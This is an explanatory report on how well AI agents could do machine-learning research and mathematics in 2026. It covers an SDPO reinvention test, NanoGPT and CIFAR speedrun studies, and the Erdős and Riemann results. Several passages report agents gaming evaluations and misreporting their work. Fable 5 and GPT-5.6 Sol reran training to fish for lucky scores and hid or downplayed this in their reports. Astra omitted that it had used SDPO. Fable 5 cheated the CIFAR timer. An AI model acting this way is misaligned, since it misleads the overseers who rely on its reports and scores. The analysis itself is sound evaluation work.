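The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, a way of training language models that researchers published in January 2026. It addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning. When a model writes a program that fails a test, the usual methods give the whole answer a low reward, which makes every token in it less likely, including the many that were fine. (AlphaGo's training had the same problem with good moves in lost games.) SDPO also uses the feedback, such as an error message. The model goes over its failed answer again with the error message in view, and this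 changes the probabilities it gives to the tokens. The training program then moves the model's ordinary probabilities towards these better-informed ones. In outline, it minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where *x* is the task, *y* is the answer and *f* is the feedback. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The training program treats the second set as fixed, so the model learns from its informed version and not the other way round.

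Suppose a loop in the program stops one item too early because the model wrote "<" (probability 0.8) instead of the correct "<=" (0.2). Given the error message, the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence at this token is 0.8 log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. It is zero at tokens where the error message doesn't change the probabilities, so nearly all the correction falls on the wrong symbol.

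SDPO is a new reinforcement-learning method, but training a model to imitate another model's probabilities was already familiar. An agent could therefore pass this test without making anything like the leap to the transformer.

Epoch AI asked two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to come up with a training technique that beat a strong existing one, write the code, run the experiments and keep improving the result. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight graphics chips for about 16 days, and no internet access.

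Neither model's method came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the gains within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

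Both models reported better results than these. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, a method with no effect matches the baseline on average, but its best run out of 10 beats the baseline by about 1.5 points and its best out of 100 by about 2.5. The transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), but its report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report didn't mention its reruns at all. Both reports also described the new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Someone who relied on the reports would have wrongly counted two inventions.

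Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so they could implement the method without having to invent it. Astra achieved the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" but didn't mention the method in its report. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several disappointing experiments, and presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

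This makes the first result harder to interpret. If a model can't fully reproduce SDPO even when given the paper, its failure without the paper might be due to poor execution as well as a lack of ideas. An agent could have had an equally good idea and dropped it because of a bug. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) had already tested execution separately by asking agents to reproduce 19 known improvements to a training program. Models at the time struggled even with detailed hints.

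The comparison is also demanding, because Epoch AI chose a published method that worked, while most research ideas fail and are never published. Many human researchers would also fail to match SDPO with 3,000 GPU-hours. The test is good evidence that these two models couldn't invent a comparable method on demand, but because it didn't include people working under the same conditions, it can't show how the models compare with a typical researcher.

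### What 77 speed records consist of

A contest called the NanoGPT speedrun provides a much longer history of human ideas. Contestants try to train a small language model, with 124 million weights, to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

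METR graded each record by how non-obvious its idea was.

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | A simple change of settings or software | Upgrading the software library PyTorch |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Increasing the amount of data per training step in three phases |
| Deep | A novel idea, or a surprising use of one from elsewhere | Adding information about pairs of neighbouring tokens at every layer |
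| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimizer |

Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster. That may look like two thirds of the 31-fold total, but successive speed-ups multiply, so logarithms give a better measure of their share:

$$\frac{\log 21}{\log 31} \approx \frac{3.04}{3.43} \approx 0.89$$

Deep and breakthrough ideas account for the other 11 percent, a factor of about 1.5. Alone, they would have cut the 45 minutes to about 30, while the shallow and moderate ideas would have cut it to just over 2. This assumes that each idea would have helped as much without the others, which is only roughly true.

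The figure of 89 percent also leaves out two things. One is what happened to the ideas outside the contest. An optimizer is the rule that turns the slope of the loss into changes to the weights. The raw change to a matrix of weights is often strong in a few directions and weak in most others, and Muon makes the strengths more equal. It does this by repeatedly applying a polynomial such as

$$p(s) = 3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

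to each strength *s*. A weak direction with a strength of 0.1 goes to 0.34 and then 0.99, and from then on stays between about 0.7 and 1.1. Muon was only the third record in the contest, but the developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. The speedrun gives no credit for that.

The other omission is the work behind the "shallow" ideas. Record 12 made training 30 percent faster mostly by switching to FlexAttention, a sophisticated new software tool that other people had built. By METR's count, ideas imported directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and ideas invented for the contest 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, the invented ideas contributed about 14 percent of the total speedup. Contestants could make large gains with simple steps partly because others had already done harder work. But they increasingly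 had to invent things themselves. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Specialist teams had built the systems, Hiverge, Locus, Aster and Station, for this kind of work. *Aster* (2026) reports that its system cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations, mainly by improving how the program moved data in and out of the chips' memory. Station found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

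METR rated all four contributions shallow to moderate, and none of the ideas originated in the contest. This is weak evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people, since recent human records look similar and deep ones are rare. METR says that four records are too few to tell, and it doesn't know how much the human partners steered the agents or how many attempts failed. The ratings are also rough, since one researcher made them with the help of an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

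### How far agents get on their own

Prime Intellect, a company that trains open AI models, tested agents without a human partner. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) reports 153 runs with 18 models on another version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Most of the progress on this version comes from better optimizers. Each agent had a machine with eight H200 chips, a rulebook and no internet, and the longest runs lasted more than eight days. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps and knew that a better method existed. The human record was 2,600 steps.

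| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of best run (days) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

Fable 5 removed 564 of the 690 steps (81.7 percent) that separated the starting program from the human record. Its lead over Opus 5 is uncertain, because Fable 5 ran three times as long and was only 35 steps ahead after 24 hours, a point at which two runs of the same model typically differ by 54 steps. For most models, Prime Intellect also started at least three runs and continued only the most promising one. The larger differences between models are more reliable, and the ranking hardly changes when Prime Intellect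 compares models after equal numbers of experiments instead of equal time.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes included limiting the size of weight updates, keeping the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training, all similar to techniques in published papers. Nearly every model found the same ideas, and the best models did better mainly because they experimented more carefully.

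Noise caused much of the difficulty. An agent could claim a record only if its average loss over eight training runs was below 3.27859. This was slightly stricter than the target of 3.28, so that a claim would succeed by luck alone only about once in a thousand tries. The margin implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between training runs. An agent would need more than 50 training runs of each version to detect an improvement of 0.0005 reliably. In 42 of the agents' runs, the model discovered that it could detect smaller differences with less compute by starting both versions from the same random seed, because they then share most of their noise.

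Weaker models often rejected an idea after one unlucky result. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models retested failed ideas after other parts of the program had changed. When Fable 5 could no longer find a single change that helped, it tried pairs of changes that made the result worse separately but better together. This can escape a small local optimum, although both changes were still known techniques.

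Kimi K3 went deeper into the mathematics of Muon. It found that the usual polynomial leaves strengths scattered between 0.68 and 1.13, and it found coefficients that bring them within 0.001 of 1 in precise arithmetic. Training with these coefficients raised the loss by 0.002, so Kimi K3 dropped them. This looks much like good research, with a hypothesis about why the method works, a simulation that took little compute and then a test in training, but the idea was still a refinement of Muon.

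Prime Intellect says it can't tell whether the lack of novelty is a limit of the models or a result of the contest. Its earlier agents had also struggled to find new ideas, possibly because they focused on other people's submissions. Cutting off access to the internet and research papers made the models slightly more creative.

An earlier test, Intology's *NanoGPT-Bench*, gave a much lower figure. Three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Autoresearch, recovered 9.3 percent of human progress on the speedrun. They used most of their computing power to tune settings. Claude Code and Autoresearch considered changes to the algorithm more often than Codex, but usually did not implement them.

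The 9.3 and 81.7 percent figures measure different things. According to Prime Intellect, NanoGPT-Bench compared agents against five months of human progress and gave them about 2.7 days, less than a third of the time Fable 5 had. Prime Intellect's version also concentrates on the optimizer, where agents can try many ideas from published papers. Still, in Prime Intellect's runs, GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent of the gap and the newer Fable 5 closed 82 percent, so a newer model could probably score much higher than 9.3 percent on NanoGPT-Bench.

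### An idea from another contest

Fable 5 found an idea that earlier contestants had missed in an image-recognition speedrun. Contestants try to minimise the time needed to train a network, on a single A100 chip, to recognise 94 percent of the small pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection. The models started from a Hiverge program that took 1.98 seconds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to improve it in five attempts each, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Fable 5 cut the time by 7.6 percent, to 1.828 seconds.

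Its main idea was to begin training on shrunken images. A 24 × 24 image has 576 pixels, while the full 32 × 32 image has 1,024, so each early step takes much less computation. The network learns a little less from each small image and needs a few more steps, but training still finishes sooner. Four of Fable 5's five attempts used some form of this idea.

People had long used the technique in speed contests with larger photographs, but it was absent from the public history of the CIFAR contest. It would probably rank as moderate on METR's scale, and in Boden's terms it is combinational creativity. Borrowing alone doesn't make an idea minor, since the transformer's inventors also borrowed components from image recognition. But this technique didn't change the design of the network or the goal of training.

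The other two models also considered shrinking the images but never tried it. In one attempt, Opus 4.8 listed it as a candidate but then wrongly recalled that a known solution already used it. Since all three models thought of the idea, the important difference was the choice to test it. Such choices are part of what researchers call research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing before the results are in.

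The automatic timer showed a 22 percent improvement for Fable 5, but much of that came from tricks. For example, Fable 5 prepared data before the clock started, had the program wait 60 seconds so that the chip could cool down and run faster, and resubmitted identical programs in the hope of getting a faster machine. It took a manual check to separate the new training technique from the cheating.

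### Why scores can rise steeply without new ideas

Even without cheating, an impressive total doesn't require an impressive idea. The average NanoGPT record made training only 4.6 percent faster, because

$$1.046^{77} \approx 32$$

which is the whole speed-up, apart from rounding. At Aster's rate of about 1.6 percent per record, the same speed-up would take some 216 records. An agent that works quickly and never gets bored could produce them, as long as enough small improvements remain to be found.

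The weak point of this strategy is that too few improvements may remain. METR compares the possible improvements to apples on a tree, with agents able to reach only the lower ones. An agent does well on a small budget because the low apples take little effort to pick. On a large budget it falls behind a person who can reach higher and keep making progress, because a second agent of the same kind looks for the same apples as the first.

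METR (2026) measured this with the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that a further 1 percent speed-up of NanoGPT takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. It then ran six agents starting from a recent record, spending more than $10,000. Their horizons ranged from zero to $3,000, so even the best agent was better value than people only up to a speed-up of a little over 1 percent.

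The two weakest models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress but had only selected lucky runs. Their final programs were no faster than the original when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, about 70 percent of which were good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept. These horizons are small compared with the estimated $250,000 of human work on the contest, reported in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The study may understate what agents can do, because METR's set-up was wasteful and experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. But METR doubts that a more efficient set-up would have raised the largest speed-up.

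Agents can also raise scores by making people faster. In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* described a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning (giving a finished model extra training). METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain from a change of model, but the pilot measured how quickly a person and an AI can make a program faster, which they could do entirely with known techniques.

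Models that know the literature, write working code and run careful experiments should therefore raise scores steeply even without new ideas. But a steep rise doesn't rule out new ideas either. Muon also entered the speedrun as one more improvement in training time, and its wider importance became clear only when other developers used it.

### When the agent has to choose the measure

All these contests provide a score. AI as Normal Technology objects that such tests cover only narrow tasks with checkable results. Its own case studies used open-ended research questions. Two other tests from November 2026 also removed some of the help that a score gives agents.

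Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes a benchmark of 25 research problems from the startup Synthetic Sciences. An agent gets 12 hours, H100 chips, and collections of papers and datasets. It can't see the criteria for judging its work, so it has to devise its own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them. One problem is to train a language model without backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight affects the loss. A good solution might well change how the field works.

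Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 0.523, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. None of the five models reached the "high-performance" level on any of the 25 problems. This is the most up-to-date of the tests, but how much the result means depends on where the startup set that level. The models also had only 12 hours for problems that researchers have worked on for years, and a human team might not have reached the level in that time either.

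METR's broader update from the same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

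Designing a useful test is like inventing a method in one way, because someone has to recognise what is worth measuring before there is a score. But the judges were METR's own staff, who have firm views about which tests they need, so a good but unfamiliar design could have seemed useless to them.

### Contamination, budgets and scale

Contamination is the presence of a test's answer, or strong hints of it, in a model's training data or tools. It is hard to avoid in public contests. In trials for the CIFAR test, Fable 5 had memorised Hiverge's whole program, and the other two models had memorised an earlier record. When METR tests agents on the NanoGPT contest, agents that start from an old record may remember what came next, but a recent record may already contain the improvements that agents find most easily. METR also doesn't know whether OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on the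 contest.

Contamination usually inflates agents' scores, so it casts more doubt on high scores such as Fable 5's 81.7 percent than on the finding that no run produced a new method. A model that has memorized a good solution may also be less likely to look for a different one. Prime Intellect's observation about access to papers supports this possibility, though it comes from only a few runs.

Short tests can understate what an agent can do. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day of Prime Intellect's test and another 284 over the following week. A one-day test would have missed half of that progress, so agents might also do better on FrontierML and NanoGPT-Bench with more time. But more time doesn't guarantee new ideas. Fable 5 got closer to the human record in the extra week by using the same kinds of technique.

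The experiments might be too small to reveal the most important ideas. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the biggest gains in efficiency come from inventions, such as the transformer, whose benefits grow with the size of the model. An idea that helps only much larger models would score poorly in a contest that trains a small model for less than two minutes. An agent would then discard the idea, as a human contestant probably would too.

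Newer models have probably already surpassed some of these results. METR's study of expenditure horizons didn't include Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, all of which did better than GPT-5.5 in Prime Intellect's runs. The 15 percent result on InnovationEval may also be out of date, but repeating the same task wouldn't show whether it is, because newer models have probably read about SDPO. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test, and each new round will need a human invention newer than the models' training data.

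## Do the AI discoveries of 2026 in mathematics and science count as leaps?

The contests in machine learning produced faster training programs but no fundamentally new method. In mathematics, AI systems achieved much more in 2026. An OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in May, and in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Both results are correct and important. Whether they are leaps depends on what was new in them, who supplied the key idea, and whether other mathematicians can build on them.

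### Points at distance one

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. This is possibly the best-known problem in combinatorial geometry, and the simplest to explain, according to a book that OpenAI (2026) quotes.

A square grid with spacing 1 has about 2*n* such pairs, because most points have four neighbours. Counting a longer distance as the unit gives more pairs. At distance √5, for example, most points have eight neighbours, each two steps away along one axis and one step along the other. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 turns these distances into 1.

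| Squared distance in the grid | Neighbours at that distance | Pairs among *n* points (roughly) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2*n* |
| 5 | 8 | 4*n* |
| 65 = 5 × 13 | 16 | 8*n* |
| 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 | 16*n* |

Each new prime doubles the number of neighbours, provided that it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. But the primes get larger, and the distance has to fit inside the grid. The best choice gives about

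$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where *c* is a constant. The exponent sinks towards 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

The model found arrangements that do. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), there is a fixed number ε above zero and a sequence of ever larger sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs at distance 1. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that ε can be 0.014. By a rough estimate, *n*^1.014 overtakes the grid's count only when *n* has more than 10²⁰ digits, which is far more points than anyone could draw. But the conjecture was about what happens as *n* grows without limit, so the result still disproves it.

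The construction starts by treating the grid's points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. In this number system 5 is no longer prime, since it equals (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Choosing between the two factors doubles the number of neighbours. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems, in which a single small prime can split into many factors and so offers many more choices. The points then lie in a space with many dimensions, but the chosen steps have length 1 in every complex coordinate. Keeping only one coordinate therefore puts the points in a plane, where those joined by these steps are still 1 apart.

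If a system of size *d* gives *n* = *A*^*d* points, each with *B*^*d* neighbours at distance 1, then

$$B^d = n^{\log B/\log A}$$

and the extra exponent stays fixed however large *d* becomes. This requires number systems in which *A* doesn't grow with *d*. Number theorists had shown in the 1960s that suitable systems exist, while working on a question that had nothing to do with points in a plane.

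Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof, but the paper lists no human authors. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof the first result an AI had produced autonomously that was exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026). People chose the problem, but the model came up with the idea of using these number systems on it.

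The mathematicians who examined the proof disagreed more about how deep the idea was. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Jacob Tsimerman, also at Toronto, thinks AI systems have an edge partly because they can keep working on difficult problems without getting overwhelmed. Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the orbital study, considers the disproof a real conceptual advance made from existing ideas.

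Mullainathan's description seems the best of these. In Boden's terms, the disproof is combinational creativity, like most of the transformer, so combining existing ideas doesn't rule out a leap. But the disproof lacks consequences so far. Several of the experts told Scientific American that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been mathematically richer, because it would probably have needed insights that apply to other problems. Proving the conjecture would have required explaining why every possible arrangement fails, whereas the model only needed to find one family of arrangements that succeeds. Sawin's improvement shows that people can build on the construction, but it gives a more precise answer to the same question. The construction would matter much more if geometers began using these number systems routinely.

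### A record without a new idea

The search for elliptic curves of high rank makes a useful contrast. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as

$$y^2 = x^3 - 2$$

Number theorists want the solutions in which *x* and *y* are both fractions or whole numbers. One is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at another such solution, and flipping the sign of *y* there gives (129/100, −383/1000). Repeating this with tangents and with lines through two known solutions gives infinitely many more. The rank, which is 1 for this curve, is the number of independent starting points needed to generate a curve's solutions in this way, apart from a finite number of exceptions.

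Nobody knows whether the rank of elliptic curves has an upper limit. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, which involves building families of curves that all have a high rank and searching them for exceptional members.

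These records are almost pure hill-climbing. A person designed the search space, and success meant finding a curve of higher rank. Three records' worth of progress in a few months is impressive for a problem this hard, but a curve of rank 32 doesn't bring anyone much closer to knowing whether a curve of rank 1,000 exists. That would take an argument about all curves, which a list of examples can't provide.

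### What the Riemann hypothesis states

The Riemann hypothesis does concern an infinite number of cases. It is about the zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann studied in 1859:

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p} \frac{1}{1 - p^{-s}}$$

The sum runs over all whole numbers and the product over all primes, so the function contains information about how the primes are distributed. The formula works only when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other complex numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

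Each zero adds a wave to the count of primes up to *x*. If the zero has real part β, the wave's height is proportional to *x*^β. When *x* is a trillion, *x*^0.5 is a million and *x*^0.9 is 63 billion, so a zero far from the line would make the primes much more irregular. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is off by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error is below about 1.1 million, and it implies a similar bound for numbers far too large to check.

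Alpöge and Claude proved this, and also proved the same statement for a wider class of functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...

### How the proof works

The proof follows a sum over primes that swings up and down. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, gives its simplest version:

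$$G(y) = \sum_{n \le y} \Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n} - 1\right) - y\log y + (1+\gamma)\,y$$

Here Λ(*n*) is log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p* and zero otherwise, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. For *y* = 10, the sum over 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 comes to 9.11, and *G* is 1.86. If the hypothesis is true, *G* always stays within about 0.046√*y* of 1.84.

The argument has three main steps:

1. For certain combinations of such sums, the proof establishes a ceiling that grows only slightly faster than √*y*. The ceiling holds on long stretches of numbers, each running from some *Y* to *Y*^1.5 (from 10,000 to a million, for instance), and there are such stretches arbitrarily far out.
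2. A zero to the right of the line would break this ceiling. If its real part were 0.6, it would add a wave that grew like *y*^0.6. The proof needs no matching floor, since a wave that goes down also comes up. So there are no zeros to the right.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either.

The last two steps use well-understood mathematics, and nearly all the difficulty lies in establishing the ceiling. Here the proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. A polynomial of degree *D* can be zero at no more than *D* points. If it is zero to order *m* at each of *N* points, meaning that its first *m* − 1 derivatives are zero there too, the limit is much stricter:

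$$mN \le D \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \le \frac{D}{m}$$

If a polynomial of degree 1,200 is zero to order 10 at every solution, there are at most 120 solutions. Stepanov's method relies on this multiplicity *m*, which is checked using derivatives, but whole numbers don't have derivatives. Alpöge compares the missing ingredient to "differentiating whole numbers" in the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

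The substitute is the theta lift, an existing operation that turns one kind of highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries. Each lift substitutes for one unit of multiplicity. For a sum over numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, or about a thousand when *X* is a million. Alpöge says this is the suggestion that would most astonish other mathematicians.

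### Who supplied the key idea?

Alpöge's published timeline starts on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI announced an AI result involving a determinant of the kind Stepanov's method uses. Alpöge recognised it as Stepanov's argument without the multiplicity. Working with Claude, he then combined two ideas in a simplified problem and looked for a setting in the real problem where the same tricks might work. The proof was complete on 16 November, and Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

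So Alpöge chose the problem, saw the significance of OpenAI's result and found the guiding analogy. Claude proposed the length of the chain and did most of the technical work, some of it outside Alpöge's expertise. It is less clear who first thought of chaining theta lifts, since Alpöge says the toy problem led "us" to examine them. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) can't tell how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill at steering AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but assumes both contributed.

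Claude's earlier attempt suggests that the steering mattered. In August 2026, Claude was asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis and produced only a partial result about the zeros, which Anthropic describes as an extension of mathematicians' ideas. But the November work could also draw on OpenAI's result and may have used a stronger model, so this isn't a clean comparison. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of work with Claude and the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. AI systems can evidently solve many problems without an expert's guidance, but an expert did guide the work that led to the year's biggest result.

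The chain of lifts is a difficult case for Zahavy's claim that language models can't make abductive jumps. No rule of logic leads from multiplicity in Stepanov's method to a chain of √*X* theta lifts. Somebody had to guess that the chain could take the place of multiplicity, and Claude made at least part of that guess. Zahavy could answer that a person had already framed the analogy, and that Claude could test its guesses by trying to complete the proof.

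### New concepts or old machinery?

Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, had not expected the proof so soon. In March 2026, according to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he said that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October he still thought the problem needed something beyond current AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. A week before the proof appeared, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected one in about 2035.

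Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching very deeply. The comparison reflects how much work Claude could do, but it understates the importance of the analogy with Stepanov, which guided Claude's search. In his March forecast, Tao also allowed for a new connection between existing areas, and the use of theta lifts in place of multiplicity may well be one.

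Specialists' first impressions also suggest that the proof relies heavily on existing mathematics. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that it appears to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a set of links between number theory and symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites from Quanta, says it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. People developed all of that mathematics. But in the statement that certified the proof, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities also refer to "the new ideas in this proof" and look forward to mathematicians explaining them.

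Few people can judge those ideas yet, because Alpöge released the proof only as 17 million lines of computer code. An automatically written version in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages. The most detailed account for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), is 265 pages long. It is still incomplete because it reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses without proving any of them outright.

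Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. If Schmidhuber is right that discovery is a kind of compression, the shorter proof is encouraging. But much of the reduction may come from tidier code, and a short program can be as hard to understand as a long one. Alpöge expects short arguments to follow fairly quickly, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in Torres's summary, thinks distilling the ideas will take years.

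### Why mathematics suits AI

Nobody had to understand the proof to know that it was correct, because Lean had checked it. In Lean, a programming language, a mathematician writes each definition and each step of an argument, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this spares mathematicians from repeatedly checking their work by hand.

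People still have to check that a machine-written proof proves the right thing. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was in Lean's standard library before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem matched the library's statement exactly. Several separately written checkers, some in other programming languages, then accepted the proof, which makes it very unlikely that the proof exploited a bug in any one of them.

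A human proof of the same hypothesis shows how unusual that is. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A specialist had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that readers using AI models had found problems in it.

Mathematics therefore gives AI systems two things that most research lacks, a goal that people can state exactly and an easy check that persuasive writing can't influence. A model can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures, and reinforcement learning can reward the successes. However, the proof checker Lean can confirm only that a theorem is true, not that the written explanation beside it shows why. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying one of OpenAI's results on fluids did not correspond to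 the written proof.

The natural sciences have no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a result in molecular biology from 950 Claude agents, and MIT Technology Review reported objections to it. Adding more agents can't settle such a dispute, because even if they check one another's reasoning, they may all be wrong if they rely on the same data or the same mistaken assumption about a cell. Settling it takes new measurements, which laboratories produce far more slowly than a computer checks a proof. Even a confirmed result might be like William Farr's finding that cholera deaths fell with height above the Thames, which was accurate but used only existing concepts. To count as a leap, it would have to give biologists something new to look for, as germ theory did.

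### Solving a problem and founding a field

A proof that only settles a question can change mathematics less than one that also creates a new subject. Niels Henrik Abel answered a famous question in 1824 by proving that no general formula made of arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. A few years later, Évariste Galois did more to change algebra when he explained which equations such formulas can solve. He did this by studying the ways an equation's solutions can be swapped with one another, an idea that grew into group theory, which mathematicians and physicists now use to describe symmetry.

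A version of the Riemann hypothesis, for equations in finite number systems, has a similar pair of proofs. André Weil proved it in the 1940s, but he had to rebuild the foundations of algebraic geometry to do so, and he went on to make conjectures that guided the field for decades. Stepanov later proved much of the same result with far simpler tools. A theorem's importance is therefore weak evidence of whether a new proof of it is a leap, since one proof can create a framework that another doesn't need.

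The AI results on fluids in 2026 show what mathematicians can lose when they get an answer without working it out themselves. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the open problem was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 3 September, Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters hardly need the answer, because their methods already work well. Mathematicians valued the problem mainly for what they might learn by solving it, and Tao worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of further advances. OpenAI announced a mostly AI-generated solution five days later.

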